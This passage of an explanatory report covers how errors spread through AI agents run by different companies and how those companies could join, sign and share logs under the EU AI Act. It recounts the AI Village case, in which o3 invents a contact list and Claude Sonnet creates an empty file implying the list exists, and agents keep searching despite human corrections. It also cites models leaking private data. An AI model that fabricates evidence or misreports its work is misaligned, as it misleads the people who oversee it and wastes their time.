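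The divided invoice system is hard to classify. The company has a contract with the vendor and another with the bank, so every pair of agents that interact has some common rules. But E and P never interact directly, and nothing binds the vendor and the bank to each other, even though E's figure ends up in P's payment. A definition based on interacting pairs can miss this gap.

Reid and colleagues note that the consequences of a cascading error often grow at each step, and they name three conditions that favour such failures:

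- Agents hand over work in free text, so a wrong output has more ways to look valid.
- Several agents share a model and therefore its blind spots.
- No agent checks the final result against the user's original request.

A company that controls all its agents can act on each condition. It can require fixed fields in handoffs, use different models and add a final check. It can also replace agents with a fixed workflow, test intermediate results for implausible values, and save states to return to. When several companies are involved, most of the additional controls need an agreement between them. The companies can define important terms, enforce common message formats, test their agents together, report incidents to one another and decide in advance how to settle disputes. They can also tag each piece of data with its origin and keep the tag attached at every handoff, a technique called taint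 tracing, for which the report cites Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI.

Terms need to be defined because two companies can use the same field and interpret it differently. Suppose an invoice is for 1,000 plus 20% tax. The vendor's field "total" excludes tax, but the company thinks it includes tax. E correctly returns 1,000 and P pays that amount, so the supplier is still owed 200, but neither company's logs would show an error.

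### How much of the framework rests on experiments

The Australian report reviews other people's research and contains no new experiments, but existing experiments support some of its claims about how errors spread. In a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic, Barrak found that a flawed plan in the first step was the largest single predictor of failure, and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. The report also cites this study for its claim that fixed fields are among the most effective ways to prevent cascades. Barrak found that structured, accountable handoffs made chains of agents markedly more accurate than simple ones. Fixed fields cannot catch every error, however, since a number field would have accepted E's 12,000. The claim that models share mistakes is based on the study of correlated errors described under dependency maps.

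In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the non-profit Sage, were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When asked to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name suggested an exported mailing list. The other agents took the file as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list, and each agent spent more than eight hours on it. Reid and colleagues point out that the group already mixed models from different companies, so diversity did not prevent the error from spreading. The case also shows that a record of messages alone can be insufficient, because the false belief spread partly through a shared file.

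The three tiers, and the judgments about which controls belong in each, are analysis. The proposals for joining records across companies have the least evidence, partly because few such systems exist. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design. When agents negotiated with other businesses, they were usually still dealing with a human.

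### What companies would need to join their records

The first requirement is a common identifier. O can send the trace identifier T1 to the vendor and the bank in the headers described earlier, but each of them has to store it. A vendor may prefer to start its own trace, since it has no reason to trust identifiers from outside. It can then keep a table linking T1 to its own identifier. If T1 is neither stored nor linked, investigators have to match records by time and amount, which is unreliable if the company sent several similar invoices in the same minute.

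Agent protocols supply part of this. A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, gives each task an identifier and has agents publish a description of what they can do and how to connect to them. The task identifier helps investigators find the messages that belong together, but it does not establish whose permission an agent was using. Payment networks have also begun to mark purchases made by agents. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

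Second, each agent needs an identity that others can check. It should distinguish running copies of the same agent and lead to a person or organisation that answers for it. A name such as "invoice-reader" doesn't show which copy acted if the vendor runs 50 copies under one account. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners.

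Technical standards for such identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues the identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with website security, where Let's Encrypt made certificates nearly universal by issuing them free and automatically. Withdrawing an identity is harder still, because nobody can notify everyone who might rely on it. Current systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which work poorly for agents that run for months.

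Third, each party needs to sign its records. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can verify. For the invoice, it could work like this:

1. O's software signs a statement that it sent the vendor a particular scan under T1, with a hash of the scan.
2. The vendor's software signs a statement that it received a scan with that hash and returned 12,000.
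3. O's software signs a statement that it received 12,000.

If the vendor later claims that E returned 1,200, its own signed statement contradicts the claim. But as Reid and colleagues note, a signature only commits the signer to a statement and does not prove that the event happened. At a handoff, two parties with different interests describe the same event, so a false statement by one is likely to conflict with the other's account. Only the vendor can observe what happens inside E. Joined records are therefore more reliable about what passed between companies than about why an agent produced it.

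Permissions also need to be signed and dated. In an example from the report, a manager authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, notices that this should have been $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, agrees to a price above the new one. A signed record of the original permission would be genuine but misleading, so the record also has to show when the manager changed the limit and whether anyone checked it at the moment of purchase.

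Finally, the companies have to keep their records for the same length of time. If the bank keeps its log for five years, the company for two and the vendor for six months, nobody can reconstruct a whole run after six months. An auditor reviewing a year's invoices at the end of December would find that the vendor had already deleted its logs for about half of them.

Companies may meet all four requirements and still have trouble joining their records, because products from Microsoft, Amazon and Google can follow different standards or implement the same one differently. Even a perfectly joined record would not settle who should pay for the mistake, because an agent's contribution to causing it is not the same as blame. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations decide in advance who answers for which part, so that accountability doesn't depend on finding one decisive agent afterwards.

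### The case against sharing

Everything above assumes that companies want to share their records, but they have good reasons not to. Invoices and messages can contain personal data. The vendor's log may reveal its prompts, its choice of model and the weaknesses of its product. A record of which agent can make payments, through which tools and up to what limit would also be useful to a thief, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft.

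Sharing is also hard to undo, because a company can no longer delete data it has sent to another organisation or control how that organisation's agents use it. A company that shares too little can usually send more later, so caution is a sensible default.

Companies also cannot safely let their agents decide what to share. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which language models summarised meetings and revealed private information in roughly 40% of cases, even when explicitly told to protect it. Those tests date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may do better. But an agent can also reveal a secret indirectly, for example by explaining why it refused a request, and a counterparty can combine small disclosures from many conversations.

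The argument for sharing is that, without it, the party with the most relevant record can decide what others learn about its own mistake. The vendor has the least reason to publish E's log when the company needs it.

Partial disclosure addresses both sides' concerns. One method replaces sensitive values with placeholders. For example, an agent works with a token that stands for an account number, and separate software inserts the real number only for recipients authorised to see it. Another method lets a party prove a fact without revealing the details behind it, such as proving that an account holds enough money for a payment without disclosing the balance.

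A third method lets companies commit to their records now and reveal them only in a dispute:

1. Each company numbers the entries in its log, adds a long random number to each one and computes a hash of the result.
2. It sends only the hashes to the others at the time.
3. If a dispute arises, it reveals the relevant entries and their random numbers.
4. The others compute the hashes again and check that they match.

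The random number is essential because, without it, anyone with an ordinary computer could hash every possible amount and find the one that matches. There are only 100 million possible amounts up to 1,000,000 when counted in cents. The numbering exposes a company that withholds an entry. Neither feature guarantees that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

To find out whether E and C share a model, the vendor and the company could each tell an auditor which model they use, and the auditor would report only "same" or "different". Banks already accept similar arrangements. In a 2025 trial by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns but not customer data.

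Partial disclosure works best when the parties know beforehand what they will need to ask. In the AI Village, an investigator might have had to read the agents' ordinary chat and files before suspecting that one empty file was the problem. For failures like that, companies could give an outside investigator their full records under a duty of confidentiality, and agree on the conditions before anything goes wrong.

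### What the EU AI Act requires

Law can compel companies to keep records that they would not keep voluntarily. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which a system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and monitor the system after sale and in operation. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, so for other systems it does not expressly require a trace identifier, the text of a handoff or a record of delegated authority.

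Two further articles set out who must keep the logs and for how long. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to providers, who develop a system or have it developed and offer it under their own name. They must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* explains that Article 26 places a matching duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Financial institutions keep their logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act*.

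None of this applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, apply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses. Paying a company's invoices is not a use of this kind, so the logging duties would almost certainly not cover the invoice system even after those dates.

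### One system in the law, several in the harm

Suppose a vendor's agent reads the monthly income on a loan application as 2,300 instead of 3,200, and a lender's agent rejects the application because of that figure. The lender's system is probably high-risk because it assesses credit.

If one provider sells the reader and the credit agent together under its own name, they can plausibly count as a single AI system. The Act's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions, and does not limit the number of agents in the system. The logging requirement would then also cover the handoff between the two agents.

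If the reader is a separate, general-purpose product, it may not be high-risk, because its intended purpose is to read documents, and its vendor may have no duty under Article 12 to make it log anything. The lender must keep its own logs, which may show that it received the figure 2,300. But the lender does not control the vendor's log, so Articles 19 and 26 do not oblige the lender to keep or obtain it. If both systems are high-risk, two complete sets of logs may exist, but none of the three articles requires the companies to use a common identifier or combine their logs.

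Article 12 could be read more widely. It asks for traceability that suits a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines to include "the specific context and conditions of use". A provider that designs a credit agent to rely on other companies' readers therefore arguably has to log where each figure came from. The log would show which vendor supplied a wrong figure, but not why its reader got it wrong. Article 25(4) also helps by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. How much of a supplier's log this covers would depend on the agreement.

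The July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), gives regulators a more direct power in some cases. The EU's AI Office can order a company to explain its system and to retain all data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. This power mainly covers systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A vendor that builds a reader on another company's model would usually not be covered, and the regulation leaves certain systems from financial institutions to other authorities. The applicant's case could therefore involve two companies, two logs and two supervisors.

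Longer retention also has legal limits. EU data protection law still applies to personal data that companies process under the Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The lender and the vendor would each need a lawful reason to keep the applicant's payslip and to show it to the other, even if both wanted to find out what had happened.
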